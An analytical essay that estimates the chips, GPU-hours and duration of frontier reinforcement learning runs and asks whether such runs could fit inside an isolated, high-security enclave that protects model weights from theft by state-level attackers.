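# Compute, hardware and duration of frontier reinforcement learning runs, and the secure enclave they would need

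## Why the size of the reinforcement learning phase matters for isolation

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build a large language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever worked. Both stages run on specialised chips in data centres and produce the model's weights, a file of numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. For years the RL stage was small compared with pre-training, but from 2024 onwards it grew by orders of magnitude. That growth affects whether a developer could protect its best model from theft by moving only the last stage of training into a small, heavily guarded facility.

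### Training and its units

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "the capital of France is", it should learn to assign a high probability to "Paris". In the RL phase, the model works on tasks, software scores its attempts, and the training procedure changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A typical task is to fix a bug in a program, and an attempt scores well if the repaired program passes its tests.

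The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a large model may have a trillion of them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, which a developer can use to resume a run after a machine fails. A speaker at an AI Engineer conference in 2026 said that a checkpoint for a model on the scale of Kimi, a Chinese model family, is about 500 gigabytes. That matches a trillion weights stored at four bits (half a byte) each, and it would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive.

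Developers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip occupied for one hour, so eight chips busy for three hours make 24 GPU-hours. Converting FLOP to GPU-hours also requires the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job achieves. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a job that achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second has a utilisation of 40%. At that rate, the invented model needs about 4.2 million H100-hours (6 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds)), or a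 little over 17 days on 10,000 chips.

### What a thief would take, and who the thief is

The weights are the obvious target because they hold the result of everything else the developer paid for, as RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

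Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the same RAND report, which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that a system could probably hold off. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by the leading state agencies. SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Such an attacker can tamper with equipment before delivery, bribe or blackmail staff, read a machine's electromagnetic emissions, or force entry with armed people. A later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes this attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes a completely isolated network for the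 weights, supervised access for everyone, routine inspection of devices and eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it.

Developers were a long way below that level when Thiergart gave her talk in May 2025. She guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The labs publish nothing that would confirm her estimate. She also said that more complex systems have more places to attack, which is a reason to keep an enclave small. Even at SL4, RAND's requirements call for an exposed surface small enough for people to review and harden comprehensively, often by hand. A security team can do that for a few dozen servers, but it would be much harder for ten thousand.

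### The partial-isolation proposal

Under the proposal, a developer pre-trains its model in ordinary data centres with good commercial security, then moves the checkpoint into an enclave, which is a physically and electronically isolated facility or part of one. The developer runs the RL phase there, and the improved weights never leave the enclave.

The plan rests on two assumptions. The first, which has decent evidence behind it, is that the model becomes most worth stealing during the RL phase. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI used a single pre-trained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from RL and other work after pre-training. This is an outside firm's account of OpenAI's internals and deserves some caution. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel,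 2026), from the same firm, makes the narrower claim that pre-training alone does not give coding assistants the ability to work through programming tasks as agents, and that RL in particular draws it out.

The weakness of isolating only the RL phase is that the pre-trained checkpoint stays outside the enclave. A state that steals it can try to run the RL phase itself, but would still lack the recipe and the compute. The recipe may be harder to guard. Thiergart noted that an algorithmic secret can amount to a couple of lines of code, and RAND has since extended its five security levels to cover such insights separately from weights. The more compute the RL phase needs, the harder it is for a thief to repeat with a stolen base model, but also the harder it is for the developer to fit inside the enclave.

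Isolating the reinforcement learning (RL) phase also relies on the run fitting inside the secure enclave. That was a safe assumption when pre-training took nearly all the compute, but whether it still is depends on how large RL runs have become.

A developed public version of this plan, with pre-training outside the enclave and RL inside, is hard to find. The closest proposal is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government fund small pilot facilities which "support inference but not pretraining" (inference is running a finished model). These would test security technology, serve government clients and, in an emergency, house models found after training to be critical to secure. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo does not say whether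 the pilot facilities would support RL. Either reading is possible, since much of an RL run is inference, with the model producing attempts, and the rest is training.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) takes the inference-only idea further. It describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for models that have finished training, with data diodes (devices that let traffic through in only one direction) and formally verified components, and argues that they can be built today with proven technology. This is much more optimistic than RAND's 2024 assessment, but it applies to a narrower task. The design assumes limited connectivity and fixed software. An RL run changes the weights continually, and its developers tend to change the code during the run, so such a facility could not simply host one.

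The *SL5 Standard* allows both training and inference inside its "Weight Enclaves", which house every system that needs direct access to protected weights. Their construction and staffing rules are far stricter than a commercial data centre's. But the standard covers only models that pass a capability threshold, which the developer designates. This seems to let a developer pre-train a model outside the enclave and move it in as it approaches the threshold, though the draft does not set out such a plan. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo similarly argued that SL5 rules would bind only small groups within a lab, because most work there needs no direct read access to the full model's weights.

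The US military offers a partial precedent for moving a model from an open site to a closed one for its last training, as the proposal requires. According to The Decoder and Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* (the latter drawing on a report by MIT Technology Review), the Pentagon plans to have copies of commercial models trained further on classified data inside accredited data centres. But the secret in this case is the data, and the arrangement does little to protect the weights because the original model stays outside with its maker.

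Harris and Harris (2025) argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that partial measures are inadequate because developers cannot add security later. They propose a new, fully secure, gigawatt-scale data centre for a national project, with security designed in from the start, and think the country might have to start building it within months. If RL has grown to need a site like that, a secure site for RL alone would be much the same building as the one they propose.

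In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states, so a developer that finishes RL in an enclave and then serves the same weights to the public has protected them for little longer than the training run. The proposal makes most sense for a model that stays inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues expect such models to exist, and their main use case is a lab close to automating AI research, which earns more by using a model for internal research than by serving it to customers.

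### Four quantities that decide it

The number of chips the run needs at once determines the enclave's floor space and how many devices somebody must source from trusted suppliers, inspect and guard.

The number of days also matters, because a developer can use fewer chips by running them for longer, up to a point. If the invented model's RL phase needs 1% of the compute of pre-training, at the same 40% utilisation, it takes about 42,000 H100-hours, which 600 chips finish in three days (1% of 4.2 million, ÷ 600 ÷ 24). If it needs as much compute as pre-training, the same 600 chips take about 290 days, and finishing in three days takes some 60,000 chips. Few developers would wait 290 days for a model while competitors release theirs. A run that occupies the enclave for most of a year also leaves no room for the next model, or for a second try if the first goes wrong.

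The more chips an enclave holds, the more power it needs. A small enclave can draw on an existing building's supply, but a large one needs its own substation and cooling plant, and attackers could get in through the equipment or contractors these require. AI Frontiers also describes attackers who analyse a facility's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to the design of the models inside.

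Isolation also depends on how much data must cross the enclave's boundary. Bringing in one 500-gigabyte checkpoint is easy, since it takes about seven minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line (arithmetic: 4,000 gigabits ÷ 10 per second) or can be done by carrying in a drive. Transfers become harder if part of the run stays outside and needs updated weights throughout. The AI Engineer speaker, discussing ordinary clusters without an enclave, said that sending a full checkpoint of that size between sites takes minutes to hours, while each update should ideally arrive within seconds. A run that sent out 1,000 full checkpoints would move 500 terabytes across the boundary (arithmetic: 1,000 × 500 gigabytes).

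That volume undermines one of the better defences available, a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. Model weights are very large files, so a limit can make stealing them slow enough to catch. RAND relies on this, and the *SL5 Standard* includes such a limit in its enclaves. But if the legitimate job sends whole copies of the model out of the enclave, the limit has to be high enough that a thief could send out a copy too.

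The RL phase could need about 600 chips or 100,000, and the size of the enclave depends on which. Six hundred H100s would fit in a room. They fill 75 servers of eight chips each, and Nvidia rates each server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so together they would draw under 0.8 megawatts before cooling. At the same rating, 100,000 H100s would fill 12,500 servers and draw close to 130 megawatts before cooling. An enclave of that size or larger would be one of the largest data centres in the world.

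## How a reinforcement learning run uses machines and time

An RL run may need hundreds of chips or tens of thousands, depending on how much computing it involves and how much of that can happen at once. In every run, the developer's machines repeat one short cycle thousands of times.

### One training step

A step begins when scheduling software sends a batch of prompts to the generators, the chips that run the current version of the model. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues on openly available models, a batch held 32 programming problems and the model attempted each one 16 times, for a total of 512 attempts, or rollouts. During a rollout, the model writes some reasoning and then issues a command, for example to open a file or run a test. An environment server carries out the command in a sandbox (a container or virtual machine sealed off from other systems) and returns the output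 as text. The model continues until it submits an answer or reaches a length limit. The environment then scores the answer, in this case by running tests on the code.

The rollouts and their scores go to the trainers. Most open models use a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, those 4 beat the average, so the trainers adjust the weights to make them more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, which wastes the work of generating the attempts. When Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5, a large Chinese open model, all attempts passed for an average of 55% of the problems.

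The trainers then send the new weights back to the generators, and the next batch of rollouts comes from a slightly different model.

### Which machines hold the weights

Generators and trainers both need the whole model. A large model does not fit on one chip, so generator chips work in groups that each hold a full copy. In the 512-rollout experiment, 192 generator chips formed 24 groups of eight, which held 24 copies of the weights. The trainers hold at least one more copy, spread across all their chips.

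Further copies of the weights can sit in the servers' main memory. *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*, from LMSYS, the group behind the widely used model-running program SGLang, describes a fast way to send out new weights that keeps an extra copy in the training servers' main memory. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a training system from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, runs a relay process on every generator machine that stores the latest weights in main memory until the generator is ready for them. A security team would have to protect that memory as carefully as the chips.

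Environment servers generally hold no model weights. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, report that most environments run on separate servers with ordinary processors and no AI chips, which receive commands and return text. Chen and colleagues rented their sandboxes from outside companies, Modal and Prime Intellect. Tasks with no mechanical test, such as writing, are an exception because a second language model often scores them. The chips that run this judge hold its weights, and if the judge is a version of the protected model, those chips need the same protection as the generators.

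### Taking turns and running at once

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the generators finish a whole batch of rollouts, the trainers update the weights, and only then does the next batch begin. Every rollout therefore comes from the same weights that the trainers are about to change, as the underlying mathematics assumes. However, most of the chips sit idle while the last few rollouts finish. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a training system, reports that this idle period takes up a large part of each batch when tasks involve long texts and tool use.

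Asynchronous systems generate rollouts and train at the same time. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a design that runs the two jobs on separate chips. The trainers send out new weights after every update without waiting for rollouts to finish. A generator pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues the same half-written rollout. On 128 H100s, a model with 7 billion weights reached the same scores about twice as fast as it did when the two jobs took turns. Chen and colleagues describe PipelineRL as the de facto standard in open-source RL.

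The drawback is staleness, the number of updates between the weights that generated a rollout and the weights that the trainers are now changing. A very stale rollout shows how an older model behaved, and training on it can make the current model worse. Under PipelineRL, a single long rollout may contain text from many versions of the model, and developers disagree about how much that matters. Piché and colleagues keep the generator's KV cache (its stored calculations) from older versions because recalculating it would take time. The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) recalculates it after every update. Sheng and colleagues found that mixing versions within a rollout slowed learning, and they let each rollout finish on the version it started with.

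An asynchronous run can use the same chips for generating rollouts and for training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes doing this for nearly all of the model's RL tasks. Once enough rollouts have finished, the rest are interrupted and the chips switch to training, so the developer does not have to choose in advance how to split the chips between the two jobs. Other systems do not allow this. For example, the software described in *Miles v0.1* will not start a fully asynchronous run on shared chips.

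### Counting the compute

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which only a fraction of the weights are active for any one token. Training on a token takes the 6 FLOP per active weight in the earlier rule of thumb: 2 for the same calculation and about 4 for a backward pass, which works out how changing each weight would change the result. For a model with N active weights, generating a token and then training on it therefore takes about 2N + 6N = 8N FLOP.

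For a hypothetical model with 37 billion active weights, an RL phase of 2 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (8 × 37 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12), a tenth of the compute for the hypothetical pre-training run in the previous section. Generation would use 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and training 4.4 × 10^23.

Real runs use more compute than the formula gives, mainly because the trainers never use some of the rollouts. In their 512-rollout experiment, Chen and colleagues launched more rollouts than they needed, kept the first to finish and discarded 60%. If the discarded rollouts contained 60% of the generated tokens, the generators would use 2N ÷ 0.4 = 5N FLOP for each token that reached the trainers, and the total would rise from 8N to 11N (arithmetic). Some methods also run each rollout through an older copy of the model for comparison, which adds less compute. Sheng and colleagues measured this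 kind of preparation at 7.3% of the time for a step.

### Why generation takes most of the chip time

Generation is a quarter of the FLOP in the formula, but it often takes more than half of the GPU-hours because generators use a chip's arithmetic capacity poorly. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the active weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. A trainer receives the finished text, so it can process thousands of tokens in parallel each time it reads the weights. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) also states that memory bandwidth limits generation, while training needs arithmetic speed.

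A generator can write many rollouts at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every rollout. Sheng and colleagues found that a chip takes nearly as long to produce the next token for fewer than 8 rollouts as for 64. But as the shorter rollouts finish, fewer remain in progress, and the chip eventually reads all the weights for only the few longest ones.

Piché and colleagues put typical utilisation during generation at about 10%. At that rate, generation for the 2-trillion-token run takes about 410,000 H100-hours (1.48 × 10^23 ÷ (10^14 × 3,600)). Training takes about 310,000 at 40% utilisation (4.44 × 10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600)). Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but 57% of the roughly 720,000 H100-hours. It takes more H100-hours than training whenever its utilisation is less than a third of the trainers'.

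In measurements on real systems, generation often takes an even larger share of the time than this. Sheng and colleagues found that it took up to 83.1% of the running time on reasoning tasks when the two jobs alternated. *Part II* (2025), which introduced a training system called ROLL Flash, gives over 70% as typical.

When the jobs run on separate chips, the developer has to decide how many each job gets. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) gave 64 of their 80 chips to generation. Other published splits vary widely.

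| Experiment | Model | Generator chips | Trainer chips | Generators' share (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piché and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 48 H100 | 80 H100 | 38% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 64 H800 | 64 H800 | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | GLM-5 | 128 H200 | 128 H200 | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 235 billion | 64 H200 | 32 H200 | 67% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 235 billion | 192 H200 | 64 H200 | 75% |
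| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion | 64 GB200 | 16 GB200 | 80% |

Several of these runs had too few generators. In the three experiments by Chen and colleagues, all of which trained models to write code with tools, the trainers spent 74%, 60% and 30% of their time waiting (in table order). In the last experiment, the 192 generators delivered 1.95 rollouts a second, but the 64 trainers could have handled 2.75. Keeping both busy would have taken about 4.2 generator chips for every trainer chip (arithmetic: (2.75 ÷ 64) ÷ (1.95 ÷ 192)). The GLM-5 run would have needed about 5, since its trainers could handle rollouts five times as fast as an equal number of generators delivered them. Both ratios are close to the 4 to 1 that Khatri and colleagues used. The experiment with more trainers than generators used a small model on maths problems without tools, which is far from what frontier developers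 do now.

For agent tasks, roughly four-fifths of the chips would generate rollouts, and all of those chips would hold model weights. The best split between generation and training also changes during a run. During the GLM-5 run, the number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51, which slowed each rollout and left the training chips idle more of the time.

These experiments also suggest that 720,000 H100-hours is optimistic. The 64 trainers ran at 10.5% utilisation, far below the 40% assumed above. Each trainer chip could handle 4.2 times as many rollouts as a generator chip delivered, and training on a rollout takes three times the FLOP of generating it. This implies that the generators ran at roughly 1% utilisation (10.5% ÷ (4.2 × 3)), counting only rollouts that the trainers used. At those rates, the 2-trillion-token run would take over 5 million H100-hours. A frontier lab with its own engineers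 and years of tuning presumably achieves much higher utilisation than outsiders trying out open-source software, but no lab publishes its figure.

### The memory floor

An RL run also needs enough chips to hold the model. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. The trainers need far more memory, because they commonly keep 16 bytes for every weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which way to change it, and how strongly), 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser uses to decide how far to move the weight. That comes to 16 terabytes, which fills 200 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

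Generators need much less memory than trainers. According to LMSYS, Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, takes up about 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight. One copy would fit on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or in practice on two servers with 16 chips in total. The smallest set of machines that could run the whole cycle for such a model is therefore about 216 chips in 27 servers. At the 10.2 kilowatts per server given earlier, these would draw under 0.3 megawatts (27 × 10.2 kilowatts). Developers can use fewer chips by moving part of the trainers' data into main memory, as Chen and colleagues did to train a 235-billion-weight model on 32 chips. LMSYS used many more in its tests on Kimi K2, with 256 H100s for training and another 256 for generation.

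Few developers would run a large job on the minimum number of chips. If the hypothetical model has a trillion weights in all, 37 billion of them active, its 720,000 H100-hours of work would take 216 chips about 139 days (720,000 ÷ 216 ÷ 24). Finishing in 30 days takes 1,000 chips, or more than 7,000 at the poor utilisation in the experiments above. The size of the enclave therefore depends on the amount of work and the deadline, and the minimum set by memory matters only for small runs.

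### What sets the minimum duration

Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. A run therefore can't be shorter than the number of updates multiplied by the shortest possible time for each. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 updates. That is 13.5 GPU-hours per update, or about ten minutes if the run used the study's usual 80 chips.

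One way to use more chips is to make fewer, larger updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how far this goes in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 H200-hours of experiments. They calculate a run's compute by multiplying problems per batch, rollouts per problem, and number of updates. The first two can be increased in parallel, but updates must happen one after another. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems per batch, it stayed at 512 even when they tried 2,048. They concluded that parallel and sequential compute are not interchangeable.

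Their models had only 4 to 8 billion weights and trained on a fixed set of maths problems, so the limit on batch size may be much higher for a frontier developer with hundreds of thousands of varied tasks. Khatri and colleagues also found that larger batches slowed learning at first but led to a better model in the end. Batch size does have a limit, but nobody has published what it is for a frontier model.

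The time for each update depends heavily on the slowest rollouts. A model must write its tokens in order, and Sheng and colleagues found that putting more chips on a single rollout speeds it up only marginally. They also found that in some tasks the longest 1% of rollouts are at least ten times the median length. In the coding tasks in *Heddle* (2026), the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median, partly because the tools were sometimes slow. Chen and colleagues recorded one slow rollout that took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. Patel and AJ point out that tasks in which the model operates a computer often last several hours, and that longer tasks slow down every iteration. If generating rollouts and training the model took turns, and each of 1,000 updates had to wait for a three-hour task, the run would last 125 days with any number of chips (1,000 × 3 ÷ 24).

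Asynchronous training avoids most of this waiting, but the limit on staleness still causes some. Suppose the longest rollout takes L seconds and the developer allows a staleness of at most k updates. The trainers can make no more than k updates during that rollout, so each update takes at least L ÷ k seconds on average, including any time that faster trainers would spend waiting.

Developers have not settled on a value for k. Khatri and colleagues found that limits of 4 and 8 worked equally well, and chose 8. Chen and colleagues allowed 16 in their two largest experiments. In Sheng and colleagues' system, rollouts were usually fewer than 3 updates old and never more than 4. When Piché and colleagues made 64 updates from each batch with turn-taking, training broke down. But with PipelineRL, the model still learned well even though some tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49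 updates (50,000 ÷ 1,024 samples per batch), probably because most of the text in each batch was much fresher. The way rollouts enter the system also matters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports severe oscillations in training when the scheduler topped up the supply of rollouts a whole batch at a time.

A developer can also drop the slowest rollouts, but in agent training these may well be the long, difficult tasks on which the model most needs training. Alternatively, the developer can pause a slow rollout and resume it in a later batch. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the updated model had to continue in a sandbox full of half-finished edits that an older version had made. They suspect that this subtler kind of staleness contributed to the run's low success rate.

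Sending out the weights also takes time. LMSYS cut the pause per update for a trillion-weight model from 53 seconds to 7.2 seconds. Over 4,000 updates, that works out to about 8 hours of waiting instead of 59. Compressing the updates could shorten the wait further. These times depend on very fast links between the machines.

### When doubling the chips does not halve the days

The 2-trillion-token run can show how these limits combine. Suppose its 720,000 H100-hours of work consist of 4,000 updates of 180 H100-hours each. With 500 chips, each update takes 21.6 minutes and the run lasts 60 days. With 1,000 chips, each update would take 10.8 minutes and the run should last 30 days.

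Suppose that the longest rollouts take 7,500 seconds, like the straggler above, and that the developer allows a staleness of 8 updates. Updates can then come no faster than one every 15.6 minutes (7,500 ÷ 8 ÷ 60). This doesn't affect the run on 500 chips, whose updates are already further apart than that. But on 1,000 chips the run now takes 43 days (4,000 × 15.6 minutes), so doubling the chips cuts the time by only 28%. Adding chips beyond about 690 saves no time (720,000 ÷ 43.4 ÷ 24).

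The developer could bring the run back to 30 days by allowing a staleness of 16, or by making half as many updates from batches twice the size. Either might produce a worse model for the same compute. A small enclave is less affected because its updates are slow enough for the slowest rollouts to finish before they are too stale. It uses each chip more efficiently than a large enclave, but the run takes longer.

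Measurements show the same diminishing returns. Sheng and colleagues kept the batch at 8,192 rollouts while adding chips, up to 1,024 H800s. Their system achieved 53.7% of a perfectly proportional speed-up on maths and 46.5% on tasks with tools, while the best of the older systems they tested achieved 33.6% and 12.9%. With sixteen times as many chips, a run would go 8.6 times as fast at 53.7% efficiency (16 × 0.537), but only about twice as fast at 12.9%. A developer with a bigger budget can offset some of this with larger batches, but Piché and colleagues expect that with enough hardware, the speed of learning will depend on how fast a model can finish a rollout and how quickly the environment responds.

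## Runs whose hardware and length have been published

Some developers have published the GPU-hours that their RL phases took, and a few have also given the number of chips and the length of the run. The longest account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It covers R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, and R1, a more polished successor. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives chips and hours for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra model, and *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from another Chinese company, MiniMax, gives chips, weeks and rental cost. Khatri and colleagues ran RL to study how it scales rather than to build a product. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a much smaller run, Evon-RL-Gen.

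In the table, an asterisk marks a calculated figure and a dash marks a missing one. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and the GB200 is newer and faster, so hours on different chips are not equivalent.

| RL run | Date | Chips | Days | GPU-hours | Share of pre-training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 512 H800 | 8.3* | 101,000 | 3.8%* |
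| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 512 H800 | 3.3* | 41,000 | 1.5%* |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | May 2025 | 576 H100 | 10* | 140,000 | – |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 512 H800 | 21 | 258,000* | – |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion weights | 2025 | GB200 | – | 100,000 | – |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | GB200 | – | 50,000 | – |
| Evon-RL-Gen | October 2026 | H200 | – | 763 | – |

DeepSeek reports that its runs lasted 198 and 80 hours. Llama-Nemotron's length in days is 140,000 GPU-hours ÷ 576 GPUs ÷ 24, and MiniMax-M1's GPU-hours are 512 GPUs × 21 days × 24. DeepSeek's shares are each run's GPU-hours divided by the 2.66 million H800-hours that went into V3, the base model for both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, derived that total from DeepSeek's V3 report (14.8 trillion tokens at about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion). If the largest run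 by Khatri and colleagues used the study's usual 80 chips, it lasted 52 days (100,000 GPU-hours ÷ 80 ÷ 24).

All of these runs would fit in a small enclave. DeepSeek and MiniMax each used 64 servers of eight chips. At the H100 server's rating of 10.2 kilowatts, each cluster would draw about 0.65 megawatts before cooling, and Nvidia's 72 servers would draw 0.73 megawatts. By comparison, pre-training V3 used 2,048 H800s for about 55 days.

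### Inside the runs

R1's own weights went through only 80 hours of RL. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero first, used its answers to prepare example data, and then started again from the V3 base model. An enclave would still have needed to house both runs, because a thief who took R1-Zero would have had most of R1's mathematical ability. RL raised R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and R1 reached 79.8%. One after the other, the two runs take less than 12 days on 512 chips (198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for R1).

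R1-Zero's run was so short partly because its tasks were short. They were maths, logic and competitive programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout that DeepSeek doubled late in the run. In each round, the generators produced 8,192 rollouts, then the trainers split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one update from each batch. The 10,400 updates therefore took 650 rounds (10,400 ÷ 16) of about 18 minutes each (198 hours ÷ 650). If each round had to wait for a two-hour coding task, the run would take at least 54 days (650 × 2 ÷ 24).

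Nvidia derived Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion weights, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The reinforcement learning run used 576 chips, which alternated between generation and training. During generation, each of the 72 servers held a full copy of the model, so a security team would have had 72 copies to guard. Nvidia also ran other work on the same cluster, which an enclave would rule out. Generation took up most of each step, and Nvidia made it 1.8 times as fast by switching it to 8-bit arithmetic.

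The MiniMax-M1 run used 258,000 GPU-hours, the most in the table. MiniMax put the rental cost at $534,700, or about $2.07 per GPU-hour. Its paper also describes the training data, which gives a rough ceiling on RL's share of total training compute. Before RL, MiniMax trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens of text. With 45.9 billion active weights, that takes about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 45.9 × 10^9 × 7.5 × 10^12), or 1.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The RL phase's GPU-hours are 18% of that, and a smaller share of all pre-training, since the existing model had already been pre-trained.

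MiniMax said in its announcement that the RL phase cost an order of magnitude less than it had originally expected. A company that sized an enclave on such a forecast would have built it for about 5,000 chips (10 × 512), or reserved 512 chips for 30 weeks. A forecast could presumably also be too low, and then the run would not fit.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test of outside estimates

The largest American laboratories do not publish tables like DeepSeek's, so most figures for their RL runs come from outside analysts. R1 provides a check on such estimates, because an analyst estimated its cost before DeepSeek disclosed it.

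Soon after R1's release in January 2025, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that the RL for R1-Zero used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. He read the number of updates (8,000) and the average rollout length (4,000 tokens) from charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper did not give the number of rollouts per update, so he took it from an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 problems with 64 attempts at each. These figures multiply to about 2 trillion tokens, and he assumed 8 FLOP per active weight for each token. A later Epoch AI article estimated the RL cost at about 20% of the cost of pre-training V3 and used this as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1.

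DeepSeek later updated its preprint for peer-reviewed publication in *Nature*, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. The updated paper gives the hours and the batch size.

| R1-Zero's RL run | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Total rollouts (arithmetic) | 524 million | 5.3 million |
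| FLOP | 6.1 × 10^23 | 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^22 (arithmetic) |
| H800-hours | 500,000 (arithmetic) | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | $1 million | $202,000 |
| Share of pre-training | 20% | 3.8% of GPU-hours (arithmetic) |

The estimate was about five times too high in GPU-hours and in dollars. Erdil also kept $1 million as his estimate for all the training that turned V3 into R1, including a second RL phase, but DeepSeek's total for that is $294,000. These are respectable results for a calculation with a missing input. Erdil had named the batch size as his biggest source of uncertainty and suggested that it might be half the 65,536 he assumed, but it was 512, which is 128 times smaller.

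That error made Erdil's FLOP figure 40 to 100 times too high if R1-Zero's rollouts averaged between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, as the range in the table assumes (5.3 million × 4,000 or 10,000 × 37 × 10^9 × 8). His cost estimate was off by only a factor of five because a second error partly offset the first. He assumed that the chips would be as productive in RL as in pre-training, where he calculated that they achieved 23% of their peak 8-bit speed. The actual work, spread over 101,000 hours, implies only about 1% to 3% on the same measure.

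Erdil calculated that RL would cost as much as pre-training only if utilisation fell to around 5%, and dismissed figures that low as unrealistic. DeepSeek's utilisation was even lower, but the run was still cheap because it involved so little computation. DeepSeek's engineers are among the best in the field at getting work out of limited hardware, yet their RL run in early 2025 was very inefficient. This suggests that outsiders' inexperience does not fully explain the 1% utilisation that the experiments with open-source software implied for generation. R1-Zero processed about 1% to 3% as many tokens as the hypothetical 2-trillion-token run in the previous section, but took 14% as many GPU-hours (101,000 ÷ 720,000).

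Erdil's cross-checks did not reveal the problem. He priced the generated text at DeepSeek's public rates and got between $600,000 and $2.2 million, but he used the same 2 trillion tokens. He also estimated that generation would take seven or eight days, close to the actual 8.3. The match looks like luck, because he assumed 8,000 rounds of generation where DeepSeek ran 650, and had a cluster of 2,048 chips in mind where DeepSeek used 512.

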